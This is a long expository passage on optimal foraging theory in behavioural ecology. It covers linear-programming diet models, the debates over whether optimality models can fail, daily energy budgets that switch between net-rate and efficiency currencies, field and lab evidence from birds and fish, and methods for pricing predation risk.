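In *Optimal foraging and community structure*, Belovsky (1986) modeled the diets of 14 species at the National Bison Range in Montana, including both insects and mammals, with body masses that ranged over seven orders of magnitude. He used linear programming, which finds the largest value of a sum when several limits, each a straight line on a graph, restrict the choices. The limits in his model were digestive capacity, feeding time and energy requirements. He reported that the diets that maximized daily energy intake agreed "very well" with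 what the animals ate.

A made-up herbivore shows how the method works. It eats *x* grams of grass and *y* grams of broad-leaved plants a day, within two limits:

- feeding time: *x*/4 + *y*/2 ≤ 300 minutes
- gut capacity: 2*x* + *y* ≤ 1,500 ml

If grass yields 8 kilojoules (kJ) per gram and broad-leaved plants yield 10, the best diet is 600 g of grass and 300 g of broad-leaved plants, where the animal reaches both limits at once. This prediction depends mostly on the limits, not the exact energy values. The best diet stays the same as long as a gram of one food yields between half and twice as much energy as a gram of the other.

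Now suppose the animal actually eats 450 g of grass and 375 g of broad-leaved plants, perhaps to avoid a toxin. The model is wrong, and a researcher who measured gut capacity independently would find that out. But a researcher might instead estimate the capacity from the amount of food the animal processes in a day, which is 2 × 450 + 375 = 1,275 ml. The animal's feeding time is still 300 minutes. With these limits, the model predicts exactly the observed diet, and it could hardly do otherwise because both limits now pass through that diet. The match would also support protein maximization and energy maximization equally well, provided the protein contents of the two foods were within a factor of two of each other.

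Hobbs and Owen-Smith challenged Belovsky's approach in the early 1990s, and he answered both. Owen-Smith, who studied the kudu, an African antelope, questioned whether the assumed constraints really limited the animals and objected that estimating those constraints from feeding behavior was circular. The dispute is therefore about where Belovsky's numbers came from, so a close fit can't settle it.

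A very close fit can be a reason for suspicion. Huggard's *A linear programming model of herbivore foraging: imprecise, yet successful?* (1994) used Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, to see how sampling error would affect the predictions for Belovsky's 14 species. If errors in the inputs are likely to scatter the predictions widely, even a correct model would be unlikely to match so many diets, and other researchers would struggle to repeat the result.

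A test on a single species had more modest results. *Predicting seasonal diet in the yellow-bellied marmot* (1997) reports that a linear-programming model correctly predicted the balance of grass-like and broad-leaved plants in eight of ten cases from April to June. The two misses at least show that the method didn't guarantee a fit.

### Whether optimality models can fail

Gould and Lewontin (1979) argued in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* that the whole approach was rigged in this way. They complained that when one adaptive explanation fails, biologists usually replace it with another, so no result ever counts against adaptation itself. In one of their examples, David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away. The males attacked the dummy, and also their own mates, much more before the eggs were laid than afterward. Barash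 reasoned that a male has more to lose from a rival before laying. When other researchers repeated the experiment with a related species, the males didn't attack their mates at all. These researchers suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in that species, and concluded that both results fitted evolutionary theory.

Gould and Lewontin suspected that Barash's males had simply got used to the dummy. They proposed showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid. This environment would distinguish the two explanations, because a male guarding his paternity should ignore the dummy, while a male reacting only to its novelty should attack it. Gould and Lewontin presented the case as a failure of adaptive reasoning, but their proposal offers a way to test the adaptive explanation.

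Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, went further, arguing that a biologist can always find, after the fact, some function that the observed behavior maximizes. They added that a biologist can always describe the environment so that the behavior fits a favored function, because only the animal's behavior shows which features of the environment matter to it. They compared this to early astronomers adding epicycles, small extra circles, to make a model of circular orbits around the earth match the planets' observed motions.

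Pierce and Ollason's best example is Richard Cowie's 1977 study of great tits, which stayed in each patch longer than his model predicted. Cowie had assumed that the difference in cost between searching a patch and traveling to the next was negligible. When he included that difference, the misfit was no longer significant. Pierce and Ollason objected that Cowie took the improved fit as evidence that the birds were foraging optimally, when he should have measured the costs.

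They were right about that. The 1986 honeybee study partly shares this weakness, since it also adjusted a cost until the predictions fitted. Without a limit on that cost, both currencies would have remained possible, but independent measurements set an upper limit that ruled one out.

Schmid-Hempel also replied to Pierce and Ollason, with Stearns, in the same issue of the journal. In *Evolutionary Insights Should Not Be Wasted*, Stearns and Schmid-Hempel (1987) thought that most of the attack rested on misunderstandings of both optimization theory and scientific method, but they accepted some of its points about the difficulties of studying foraging. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) later argues that optimality models remain valuable whether or not adaptationism, the broader outlook that Gould and Lewontin attacked, is right. A researcher looking for a bee's currency needs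 one that predicts what she does, and can find it without showing that selection has made her perfect.

Some function will always fit behavior that a researcher has already seen. But a function fitted to behavior at one feeder may not work at the next, and the researcher can measure the costs before looking at what the animal does there. Moffatt's experiment was close to what Pierce and Ollason had asked of Cowie. It measured a cost that a successful model had assumed, and the result went against the model. Defenders of efficiency could still propose another cost, such as keeping warm or wear on the wings. To show that the new cost was more than a way to rescue the model after the fact, they would have to measure it first, keep it fixed, and predict the loads at a distance and flow that nobody had yet tried.

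## One goal behind several currencies

The early theorists who rejected efficiency compared the energy left over from a single choice. Ydenberg and colleagues also compared the energy left over, but they totaled it over a whole day. They assumed that an animal feeding itself maximizes its net energy gain over the day, a goal that Alasdair Houston had described in 1987. They showed that this one goal leads the animal to maximize net rate under some conditions and efficiency under others.

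### Two limits on a day's feeding

An animal must stop feeding when its time runs out, after *T* minutes. It must also stop once it has taken in *K* joules, the most energy it can digest in a day. Suppose that a way of feeding brings in *b* joules per minute and costs *c*. The day's net gain depends on which limit stops the animal:

- If time runs out first, it feeds for *T* minutes and gains (*b* − *c*)*T*.
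- If it reaches its digestive limit first, it feeds for *K*/*b* minutes and spends *cK*/*b*, which leaves *K*(1 − *c*/*b*).

*T* and *K* are the same however the animal feeds. When time is the limit, the best option is therefore the one with the highest net rate, *b* − *c*. When digestion is the limit, the animal takes in *K* joules whichever option it chooses, so it can gain more only by spending less to get them. The best option is then the most efficient one, which has the smallest *c*/*b*.

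Suppose that option 1 brings in 2 J a minute and costs 1 J, that option 2 brings in 5 J and costs 3 J, and that the animal can digest 1,000 J a day. If it uses one option all day, its net gain is:

| Minutes available | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 J | 200 J |
| 200 | 200 J | 400 J |
| 300 | 300 J | 400 J |
| 400 | 400 J | 400 J |
| 500 | 500 J | 400 J |
| 600 | 500 J | 400 J |

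Option 2 gives the larger daily net gain when the animal has less than 400 minutes, and option 1 does when it has more. An observer who saw only 150-minute days would see the animal choose option 2 every time, rule out efficiency, and conclude that it maximizes net rate. The observer would then wrongly predict option 2 for a 600-minute day, when the animal takes option 1. Watching more short days would not help, because net rate and daily net gain predict the same choice on all of them.

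An inferred currency transfers to a new environment as long as the same limit stops the animal whichever option it uses. Otherwise, it may still predict correctly, but only by luck. For example, when the day lasts between 200 and 400 minutes, the animal would fill its gut using option 2 but run out of time using option 1, and net rate still happens to predict the better option. If the animal could digest 2,000 J, the switch would come at 800 minutes instead of 400, so a change of diet could also alter its choices even if the days stayed the same length.

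The switch is less abrupt if the animal can divide its day between the options. It then does best with option 2 alone on days of up to 200 minutes, option 1 alone on days of 500 minutes or more, and a mixture in between. On a 400-minute day, 333 minutes of option 1 and 67 of option 2 bring in a net 467 J, more than either option alone. An observer could easily mistake such a mixture for random error.

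Ydenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the model simplifies digestion. In reality, an animal's gut limits how fast it can process food, so the animal may alternate between feeding and resting many times a day. It can also exceed its daily energy limit for a while by burning fat.

### Resting costs and animals that stop early

The formula for the digestive limit treats the rest of the day as free, but a resting animal still uses energy. Charlton and Houston note that efficiency may need correcting for this before it maximizes the day's net gain. If resting costs *c*ᵣ per minute, an animal that fills its gut and then rests ends the day with

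*K* − *c*ᵣ*T* − *K*(*c* − *c*ᵣ)/*b*

Only the last term depends on how the animal feeds, so it should choose the option with the highest *b*/(*c* − *c*ᵣ). Nolet (2002), in *Efficiency as a foraging currency in animals attaining a gain below the energetic ceiling*, calls this the foraging gain ratio.

Correcting for the energy used in resting can change the prediction. If resting uses 0.6 J a minute, the switch between the two options comes at 325 minutes instead of 400. A slower option that brings in 1.6 J a minute and uses 0.9 J is less efficient than option 1, with a ratio of 1.78 against 2, but its foraging gain ratio is higher, at 5.33 against 5. On a 1,000-minute day, the slower option leaves the animal with 212.5 J, compared with 200 J from option 1. An observer who ignored the energy used in resting would wrongly conclude that an animal choosing the slower option was wasting energy.

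Many animals stop feeding before they reach either limit because they have eaten enough. An animal that needs a net 100 J can get it from 100 minutes of option 1 or 50 minutes of option 2, if resting uses no energy. Energy gain alone then gives no reason to prefer either option. Ydenberg and colleagues suggest that the risk of predation could favor either one, since option 2 exposes the animal for less time, but feeding faster may leave it less watchful.

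Nolet extended the argument to these animals by assuming that spending energy does harm beyond the loss of the energy. The animal should then reach its target by spending as little energy as possible, which again means choosing the option with the highest foraging gain ratio. In the example, option 1 uses 100 J and option 2 uses 150 J.

Efficient feeding therefore doesn't show that an animal's gut is full. A 200-minute day would distinguish the two explanations. An animal that maximizes its daily net gain should take option 2, which brings in 400 J compared with 200 J for option 1, while one that needs only 100 J and avoids effort should take option 1.

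The extension does not specify how much an animal should aim to gain. For growing ruminants, Nolet used a measure of how efficiently they use oxygen, approximately (*B* − *C* + *C*ᵣ)/*C*, where *B* is the energy taken in over a day, *C* is the energy spent and *C*ᵣ is the basal part of *C*. Earlier researchers had found that ruminants eat about as much as this measure predicts. In Nolet's simulations of growth, oxygen use per unit of body mass was lowest at the intakes observed in real animals.

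### Parents feeding young

Most of the animals whose behavior had matched efficiency were collecting food for others. Ydenberg and colleagues call this provisioning, as opposed to feeding, and argue that it has different limits. A parent's gut does not cap how much food it can bring to the nest. But the parent must eat enough to replace the energy it uses, and it cannot keep using more than it can digest, so *K* limits its work. They assumed that a parent maximizes the total energy it delivers in a day while balancing its own energy budget.

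Let *b* now be the energy that a parent delivers per minute of delivery work, *c* the energy it spends per minute on that work, and *s* its net energy gain per minute when it feeds itself. If energy is the limit, the parent can spend a fixed part of *K* on deliveries. It delivers *b*/*c* joules for each joule it spends, so it should maximize efficiency.

If time is the limit, the parent spends *t* minutes on deliveries and the other *T* − *t* minutes earning back what they cost:

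*s*(*T* − *t*) = *ct*

Solving for *t* and multiplying by *b* gives the day's delivery:

total delivered = *bsT* / (*s* + *c*)

The best option is the one with the highest *b*/(*s* + *c*). When self-feeding is slow, *s* is small and the parent should come close to maximizing *b*/*c*, or efficiency, because each joule it uses takes a long time to replace. When self-feeding is fast, *c* hardly matters and the parent should maximize *b*, its gross rate of delivery. Suppose one option delivers 2 J a minute and uses 1 J a minute, while another delivers 5 and uses 3. The parent should switch from the first to the second when *s* rises above a third of a joule a minute.

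Time is the limit both before and after that switch. A currency inferred for parents in one place may therefore fail in another where time is also the limit, if they can feed themselves much faster there.

Ydenberg and colleagues worked out two examples from published estimates, with time as the limiting factor. A starling collects prey in a patch where each item takes longer to find than the last, then carries its load home. As its net self-feeding rate rises from 5 to 40 watts (joules per second), the best time to spend in the patch falls from 170 to 70 seconds. A black tern carries one item per trip, so its choice is how fast to fly. As its self-feeding rate rises from 5 to 20 watts, its best speed rises from 10 to 15 meters per second, the fastest it can fly.

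### Field evidence from birds

Ydenberg and colleagues proposed testing the model by changing how fast a parent can feed itself without changing the food it collects for its young. The tern experiment they cite came close to this test. In *Efficiency-Maximizing Flight Speeds in Parent Black Terns*, Welham and Ydenberg (1993) measured the flight speeds of ten terns carrying fish to their chicks from a stocked enclosure in a Canadian marsh. They moved the enclosure every two days to vary its distance from the nests, which widened the gaps between the speeds that would maximize efficiency, net rate and daily delivery.

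Efficiency gave the best predictions, and the other two currencies had the terns flying too fast. Welham (1993), in *Provisioning Strategies of Parent Black Terns*, compared the energy each currency would require with an estimate of the most a bird or mammal can sustain:

maximum daily expenditure = 1,713 × *M*^0.72 kJ

where *M* is body mass in kilograms. For a 53-gram tern this comes to about 206 kJ. Parents with chicks of this age forage for 16 hours a day, but at the speed that maximizes delivery they would pass the limit after 10 hours, and at the speed that maximizes net rate after 12.

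That doesn't fully explain why the terns were efficient, because a tern flying at the most efficient speed stays below the limit even after 16 hours. She could deliver more by speeding up until she reached it. Welham calculated the best speeds for a tern that does this, and the terns flew more slowly than those speeds.

The gap is harder to dismiss under natural conditions. When Welham repeated the calculations for parents catching insects in the marsh, even the speed that maximized delivery required only 60 to 71% of the sustainable limit. Slow self-feeding brought the three currencies' predictions closer together, as the model implies, but efficiency still predicted best. Tern nests often lose a chick to starvation, so extra food should have had some value, although flying faster would have added little. Welham suggests that the terns keep a safety margin in case feeding gets worse. That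 is plausible, but it means their goal includes more than maximizing the day's delivery.

The longspur evidence is weaker. Welham reports that the flight speeds of parent longspurs fitted efficiency, but that the predictions were hard to separate without an experimental manipulation. McLaughlin and Montgomerie, who studied the longspurs, also thought that parents could easily meet their chicks' needs in most years. If so, neither limit would explain the parents' behavior. In Alejandro Kacelnik's 1984 study of parent starlings, efficiency predicted the loads quite well, but a currency called family gain did better. Family gain is the energy delivered minus the energy used by the parent and the brood.

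Wheatears, small ground-feeding songbirds, are a clearer exception. In *The Loading Effect in Central Place Foraging Wheatears*, Carlson and Moreno gave five parent birds cups of maggots and mealworms and counted how many they carried home at a time. The loads matched those that would maximize delivery rate. The loads predicted to maximize efficiency were larger, and in 8 of 15 cases they contained more prey than any bird was seen to carry.

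The provisioning model can account for this, since four of the five birds averaged less than two seconds per visit feeding themselves at the well-stocked cups, and parents that feed themselves so quickly should be close to maximizing rate. But this explanation comes after the fact, and the terns also had an unusually rich source of food, yet flew more slowly than the delivery model predicted. They could use that source for only part of the day, so they may have been responding to their usual, slower rate of feeding.

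Birds feeding only themselves provide some evidence for net rate. Reurink, Hentze and colleagues (2015), in *Site-specific flight speeds of nonbreeding Pacific dunlins*, timed flocks of these shorebirds flying between feeding spots on four mudflats. Average airspeeds were 16.5 and 15.9 meters per second on the two flats whose sediments suggested more food, and 14.8 and 13.9 on the other two. A dunlin maximizing net rate should fly faster where food is richer, because each second of flight there takes away more feeding, while one maximizing efficiency should always fly at the speed that uses the least energy per meter, about 15.8 meters per second. However, Reurink and colleagues assumed that dunlins maximize net rate and used the flight speeds to estimate how much the birds ate, rather than measuring it.

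Ydenberg and colleagues also cite a study in which parent starlings flew faster between a feeder and the nest when the feeder offered more food. The provisioning model predicts this increase in speed, but a richer feeder makes it easier to collect food for the parent as well as for the young, so the study isn't the clean test they wanted.

### Changes in behavior without a change of currency

An animal that always maximizes its net rate of energy gain may work hard in rich conditions and save energy in poor ones, which can look like a switch from maximizing rate to maximizing efficiency. Suppose one way of searching uses 1 J a minute, and another uses 3 J but finds twice as much food. The second has the higher net rate only if the first brings in more than 2 J a minute. Norberg (2021), in *To minimize foraging time …*, develops this argument for animals that meet their energy needs in the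 shortest possible time. Norberg had found that goldcrests, tiny woodland birds, hovered for food 5.29 times a minute in autumn but only 0.23 times in early spring, when prey was much scarcer.

The same reasoning applies to the honeybees that Stabentheiner and Kovac describe as switching from maximizing net rate to maximizing efficiency when syrup flows slowly. If a bee cannot drink any faster, using less energy raises both its net rate of energy gain and its efficiency.

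Kestrel behavior is harder to explain by net rate. Norberg cites Dutch measurements in which hunting on the wing brought in 11 times as much net energy per unit of time as hunting from a perch in winter, and 30 times as much in summer. Yet kestrels spent only 19% of their hunting time on the wing in winter and 32% in summer. Norberg treats the summer increase as a move toward saving time, but a bird that maximized its net rate would hardly have used the perch at all. Hunting on the wing also takes eight times as much energy, and Ydenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which male kestrels feeding young routinely reached their sustainable limit. The daily model predicts a mixture of methods when both time and energy are short, although the kestrel figures don't establish that this is why the birds used both.

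Conversely, an animal may keep behaving the same way because it can't do otherwise. Norberg earlier proposed that seabirds should fly faster when they have chicks to feed. Elliott and Gaston (2005), in *Flight speeds of two seabirds*, found that northern fulmars did, while Brünnich's guillemots flew no faster than when they were incubating eggs. They suggest that guillemots, which are heavy for their wings, have less scope to change speed and can adjust only by losing weight. The guillemots' constant speed is therefore little evidence of whether their goal had changed.

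### When hard work damages the body

Daily energy gain can also fail as a goal, because a parent that delivers more food today may be less likely to survive the winter. Welham simulated tern families through the 21 days before the chicks fly, varying how quickly the parents caught prey from day to day. Under seven sets of feeding conditions, parents maximizing net rate raised almost exactly as many young as parents maximizing efficiency. But the parents maximizing net rate lost weight, which reduced their expected lifetime reproductive success. It was up to about 30% higher for the parents maximizing efficiency.

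Simulated parents did better still when they adjusted their flight speed and their share of the food to their own weight and their chicks' weight, especially when food was scarce. Maximizing efficiency came close to this best policy when feeding was good, but the parents' fitness depended on more than efficiency.

Other models track both a forager's energy reserves and its physical condition, which hard work can damage. When condition matters, no simple currency describes the best behavior. The best behavior depends on the animal's reserves, its condition and the time of day, and it changes greatly with the modeler's assumptions about predators. The animal may do best with an option that uses energy more slowly than the most efficient one. It maximizes its reproductive value, which is the future reproductive success expected of an animal in its state.

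The original two options show why the currency fails. Suppose that the wear caused by spending one joule harms a bird's prospects as much as losing *w* joules of reserves. A minute of option 1 is then worth 1 − *w*, and a minute of option 2 is worth 2 − 3*w*. If *w* is below 0.5, the bird should take option 2, as if it were maximizing net rate. If *w* is between 0.5 and 1, it should take option 1, as if it were maximizing efficiency. Above 1 it should rest, provided that resting doesn't harm its prospects. A hungry bird has a low *w*, because each joule of reserves is worth more to it. It could therefore take option 2 in the morning, when it is hungry, and option 1 in the afternoon, when it is less hungry, even if the food and the energy needed to get it are the same and plenty of time is left.

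## What choices between options cannot show

Wear can change a bird's choice between two ways of feeding because one takes more work than the other. If both took the same amount of work, wear would lower the value of each equally, and the bird would choose as if wear did not matter. The same is true of anything else that is equal across the options, however much the animal cares about it.

Danger is a good example. Suppose that each way of spending time is worth

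value = *R* − *wD*

where *R* is its net rate of energy gain and *D* is the danger it brings per minute. The weight *w*, which now applies to danger instead of wear, is the energy an animal would give up to avoid one unit of danger. The animal prefers option 1 to option 2 when

(*R*₁ − *R*₂) − *w*(*D*₁ − *D*₂) > 0

If the options are equally dangerous, *D*₁ − *D*₂ is zero and *w* drops out. Say that walking for food brings a bird a net 3 J a minute and flying brings 2 J, that each exposes it to one unit of danger, and that resting is safe but uses 0.5 J a minute. The options then have these values:

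| | *w* = 0 | *w* = 2 | *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Flying | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| Resting | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Walking is 1 J a minute better than flying in every column. An observer who offers the bird only these two options will see it walk every time, and can't tell whether it is fearless or terrified. Either bird appears to maximize only net rate, and net rate will keep predicting its choices wherever walking and flying are equally dangerous.

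The weight *w* matters again once the bird can rest. If *w* is above 3.5, the bird stops feeding, and an observer who relied on net rate would not expect this. The observer could then measure *w* by making the food richer until the bird starts to feed. If it starts when walking brings in 4.5 J a minute, *w* is 5.

### Starlings that could walk or fly

*To walk or to fly?* (Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik, 2001) provides some of the best evidence for net rate. Starlings could get food either by walking, which is slow but takes little energy, or by flying, which is fast but takes a lot of energy. The experimenters set the amount of flying needed for one reward at 11 different values, and at each value they adjusted the amount of walking until the birds chose the two equally often. The amount of walking at this indifference point can be compared with each currency's prediction, whereas a simple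 preference would show only which option the bird valued more.

The predictions are easy to derive if handling time is left out. Let a reward yield *g* joules, and let flying for it take *t*ᶠ seconds at a power of *p*ᶠ watts. The bird should be indifferent when walking, at *p*ʷ watts, takes:

- *t*ᶠ seconds, if it maximizes gross rate
- *g* / (*g*/*t*ᶠ − *p*ᶠ + *p*ʷ) seconds, if it maximizes net rate
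- *t*ᶠ × *p*ᶠ/*p*ʷ seconds, if it maximizes efficiency

With illustrative values of 500 J for the reward, 50 watts for flying and 2 watts for walking, the indifference points are:

| Flying per reward | Gross rate | Net rate | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 2 s | 2.5 s | 50 s |
| 4 s | 4 s | 6.5 s | 100 s |
| 6 s | 6 s | 14 s | 150 s |
| 8 s | 8 s | 34 s | 200 s |

Gross rate and efficiency each predict a straight line, but net rate predicts a curve that gets steeper as it rises. When flights are short, the curve almost coincides with the line for gross rate. For 10-second flights, which use as much energy as they bring in, it meets the line for efficiency. If the experimenters had tested only one flight time, at either end of the range, two currencies would therefore have made the same or nearly the same prediction. Testing 11 flight times also let them examine the shape of the response.

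The birds' indifference points supported net rate over both alternatives, in their overall pattern and in their actual values. This is a stronger result than most of the bee studies produced, because the currencies' predictions differed widely and only those of net rate came close to the observed values.

But the starlings foraged for only a fraction of the time available, and none of the three currencies explains why a bird would sit still when it could be gaining energy. *To walk or to fly?* offers two explanations, one about fitness and one about how the birds make decisions.

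The cancellation argument explains this in terms of fitness. Resting and foraging may differ in danger, or in some other factor unrelated to energy, while walking and flying differ little in that factor. Net rate would then predict the choice between walking and flying but not the choice between foraging and resting.

The other explanation is that the experiment made the work too predictable. A wild starling can't predict which probe of its beak will turn up a grub, but these birds had to complete a fixed amount of work for each reward. Laboratory animals on such schedules often pause after a reward, when the next one is furthest away. The resting might therefore come from a decision rule that works well with unpredictable prey, and might serve no purpose in the cage.

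### Why the starlings rested

An earlier experiment found the same split between the two choices. Bautista and colleagues (1998), in *Optimal foraging and beyond*, kept starlings in cages where they had to earn all their food by walking or flying. A hard treatment required more work than an easy one for the same food. The birds' preferences between walking and flying were incompatible with efficiency but fitted net rate when it was calculated over foraging time alone. Neither currency fitted when the calculation included the rest of the day. The birds rested more than 90% of the time in both treatments, so they weren't short of time.

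That is awkward for the idea that an animal with time to spare should feed efficiently. Danger offers a way out, which Ydenberg and colleagues had touched on when they noted that a faster way of feeding exposes the animal for less time. Suppose that a bird needs to end the day with *N* joules more than it started with, and that resting uses *c*ᵣ joules a minute. If foraging brings in a net *R* joules a minute, then over a day of *T* minutes the bird must forage for

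(*N* + *c*ᵣ*T*) / (*R* + *c*ᵣ) minutes

To keep its foraging time as short as possible, the animal should choose the option with the highest net rate, and then rest. This holds whether foraging is slightly or extremely dangerous, as long as walking and flying are equally dangerous. One motive could therefore explain both why the animal chooses the highest net rate and why it rests for so long.

The argument fails in one respect, because the starlings didn't keep to a fixed target. A bird that needed *N* joules would have worked until it had them. In the hard treatment, the starlings worked more but ate less and weighed less. They also used less energy over the whole day, partly because their metabolism was lower at night.

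Experiments in J. R. Fotheringham's 1998 Oxford thesis give some support to the idea that predictable work was the problem. They compared starlings that had to make a fixed number of flights for each pellet with starlings that had a fixed chance of a pellet after every flight. As food became harder to earn, the birds on the predictable schedule ate less and lost weight, while those on the unpredictable one maintained their intake and weight.

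Researchers in Groningen later used the unpredictable schedule over a wider range, from 2 flights per pellet to about 6. Their starlings' daily flying time rose from 32 to 136 minutes, and they used 43% more energy. But they still lost about a fifth of their weight, and foraging took up only 42% of daylight hours, including time spent handling food. Unpredictable rewards seem to make starlings work harder, but not for the whole day.

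The Groningen team found that neither time nor digestion was limiting its birds, and thought the most likely explanation was that hard work harms the body. The choice between walking and flying is evidence on this, because flying is much harder work and the harm would not cancel out between the two options. Suppose that every joule a starling spends does as much harm as losing another half a joule. In the earlier example, the indifference point for 6 seconds of flying would then move from 14 seconds of walking to 44. An effect that large should have been obvious in an experiment where net rate predicted the actual values well. If hard work does keep starlings on their perches, the harm probably depends more on the time spent foraging than on the energy used.

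By contrast, neither starling experiment can test the danger explanation, because neither varied the danger. The laboratory had no hawks, though the birds may have kept the caution they had in the wild. An experimenter could vary the danger by hanging a model hawk above the cage or adding cover. If danger explains the resting, the birds should change how long they forage but keep the same indifference points, unless the hawk makes flying more dangerous than walking.

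How a bird divides its day also depends on whether foraging leaves it any spare time. *Test of theory of foraging mode* reports that wild goldcrests foraged all day without a break in late autumn, winter and early spring, continuing into dusk. In summer, adults with no young to feed often rested, preened and sang.

### Putting a price on danger

To measure the weight an animal gives to danger, an experimenter has to make some options more dangerous than others, and the animal has to notice the difference. *Behavioral decisions made under the risk of predation* (Lima and Dill, 1990) reviewed growing evidence that animals do notice and change their behavior to reduce the risk.

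James Gilliam worked out in his doctoral thesis how a young fish should trade growth against danger. In a population near equilibrium, it should choose the habitat with the lowest ratio of mortality rate to growth rate, which gives it the best chance of reaching adult size alive. If the population is growing at a rate *r*, offspring born sooner count for more, and the ratio to minimize becomes

(*μ* + *r*) / *g*

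where *μ* is the mortality rate and *g* the growth rate. Take a safe habitat where *μ* and *g* are both 1, and a dangerous one where *μ* is 3 and *g* is 2. When *r* is zero the safe habitat is better, with a ratio of 1 against 1.5. When *r* is 2 the dangerous one is better, with 2.5 against 3. The right choice depends on what the population is doing, even if nothing about the two habitats has changed.

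Gilliam and Douglas Fraser tested a version of this rule in 1987 on juvenile creek chubs, a kind of minnow. The fish could hide in a refuge or feed on worms in areas that differed in food and in the number of adult chubs, which eat young ones. A fish that needs an amount *F* of food and feeds at rate *f* is exposed for *F*/*f* minutes, so its chance of being eaten is roughly *μF*/*f*. It should feed where *μ*/*f* is lowest and hide the rest of the time. If one area is three times as dangerous as another, the fish should choose the more dangerous area only when it can feed more than three times as fast there.

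This prediction has no weight to adjust, which makes it easier to refute than net rate minus *wD*. Gotceitas, in *Foraging and predator avoidance*, notes that the prediction held for the minnows, whereas models based on net rate commonly fail when feeding sites differ in danger. But because *F* has dropped out of the comparison, an observer cannot infer how much food the fish needs from its choice of feeding area, and would have to see how long it stays in the refuge.

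Abrahams and Dill (1989), in *A Determination of the Energetic Equivalence of the Risk of Predation*, tried to express danger in units of food. They watched how groups of ten guppies divided themselves between two feeders, one of which carried a risk of predation. They assumed the fish formed an ideal free distribution, in which each fish goes wherever it does best until none can gain by moving.

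Suppose that two feeders each supply 10 J a minute to a group of ten guppies. Without a predator, five guppies should settle at each feeder and get 2 J apiece. If a predator near one feeder leaves four guppies there and six at the other, the four get 2.5 J each and the six get 1.67 J. Since no fish gains by moving, the extra 0.83 J a minute must just offset the danger. We can use this figure to predict behavior in a new environment, where raising the dangerous feeder's supply to about 14.2 J a minute should bring the guppies back to five at each.

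Abrahams and Dill tested each sex separately at all nine combinations of three risk levels and three diet levels. The effect of danger depended on both sex and diet. It was strongest at the intermediate diet level in females and weakest at that level in males. The extra food needed to offset danger on one diet therefore can't be assumed to be the same on another, even for the same species in the same tank.

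Moody, Houston and McNamara used models of this situation to criticize the method. In their models, richer food at both feeders draws more animals to the dangerous one if the animals' future prospects stay the same, but fewer if the rich conditions will last indefinitely. This may be because an animal with better prospects has more to lose by dying. An experimenter who sets the food level has to guess how long the fish expect it to last.

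Moody and colleagues also considered whether animals in a group dilute the danger for one another. If the predator in the example takes one guppy at a time, each fish at the dangerous feeder is safer with four companions than with three. The same split of four and six then implies that 13.3 J a minute, not 14.2, would restore an even division. They found that, with this kind of dilution, there may be more than one stable way for the animals to divide. Defenders of the method replied that dilution was a useful addition to the theory but did not make the method unsuitable for measuring such trade-offs.

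A more basic worry is that real animals often don't form an ideal free distribution, even without a predator. Kennedy, Shave and colleagues (1994), in *Quantifying the Effect of Predation Risk on Foraging Bullies*, avoided the assumption by testing upland bullies, small freshwater fish, with five different ratios of food between two sites. This allowed them to separate the fish's avoidance of the dangerous site from their response to food. The standard equation for doing this is

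*n*₁/*n*₂ = *b*(*q*₁/*q*₂)^*s*

where *n* is the number of fish at each site and *q* the food supplied there. The bias *b* captures avoidance, and *s* is the fish's sensitivity to food. A split of four and six at equal food gives a *b* of 0.67 whatever *s* is. But *s* determines how much food it takes to overcome that bias. If *s* is 1, the dangerous site needs 1.5 times as much food as the safe one, and if *s* is 0.7 it needs almost 1.8 times as much. The experimenter can find *s* only by changing the ratio of food, so even a perfect measurement at equal food would not be enough.

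### When to leave a dangerous patch

Joel Brown's method, published in 1988, measures danger by how much food an animal leaves behind. Brown reasoned that it should quit a patch when its harvest rate has fallen so far that

*H* = *C* + *P* + *MOC*

Here *H* is the harvest rate at that moment, *C* is the energy that foraging uses, *P* is the cost of predation, and *MOC*, the missed opportunity cost, is the value of what the animal could be doing instead. Ecologists call the food left at this point the giving-up density.

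Brown tried this on four species of seed-eating rodents in Arizona. He mixed 3 grams of millet into 3 liters of sifted soil in aluminum trays and set the trays under bushes and in the open. After a night or a day of foraging, he weighed the remaining seeds and used footprints to identify the last visitor. The amounts left behind differed consistently between species and between bush and open ground.

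If one animal uses two trays that differ only in danger, *C* and *MOC* are the same at both, so the difference in *H* is the difference in *P*. Suppose that a rodent harvests 40 J a minute when 1 gram of seed remains, and proportionately less as the seed runs down. If it leaves 0.5 grams under the bush and 0.9 grams in the open, it quits at 20 J and 36 J a minute, so the extra danger in the open is equivalent to losing 16 J a minute. This comparison doesn't show how much the rodent fears being under the bush, because the 20 J a minute includes energy use, danger and missed opportunities together. The experimenter would need another comparison for each of these. Computer scientists have since studied the general problem of recovering several weights from several environments.

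The theory also explains why the price of danger keeps changing. In a common version,

*P* = *μV* / *v*

where *μ* is the chance of being killed per minute, *V* is the animal's reproductive value if it survives, and *v* is how much one more joule would add to that. The weight *w* on danger is therefore *V*/*v*, and it depends on the animal's circumstances. Suppose that a well-fed animal expects four offspring, and another kilojoule would add 0.01. It should give up 400 kJ to avoid certain death, or 40 J a minute to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each minute. A hungry animal that expects three offspring, and would gain 0.03 from a kilojoule, should give up only 10 J a minute to avoid the same danger.

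As the water got shallower, juvenile steelhead trout offered food from a feeding device in a stream would use it only if it delivered food much faster. In water 20 cm deep or less, they refused to use the device even at extreme rates of delivery, presumably because predators could reach them too easily. An experiment like this can show that the rate needed to attract the fish is above the highest rate offered, but not how far above.

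Besides leaving a patch early, an animal can protect itself by looking up for predators while it feeds, which Brown (1999) modeled in *Vigilance, patch use and habitat selection*. A vigilant animal harvests more slowly at any given density of food, so it may leave more seeds behind partly because it has been watching for owls. An ecologist who estimated its harvest rate from the remaining seeds alone, using the rate of an animal that never looks up, would overestimate *H* and therefore the cost of danger.

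### Feeding next to other starlings

The presence of other animals can raise the same difficulty as danger. A starling that feeds differently near other starlings may be maximizing something new, or it may still be maximizing its rate of gain under conditions the others have changed, for instance by eating some of the food.

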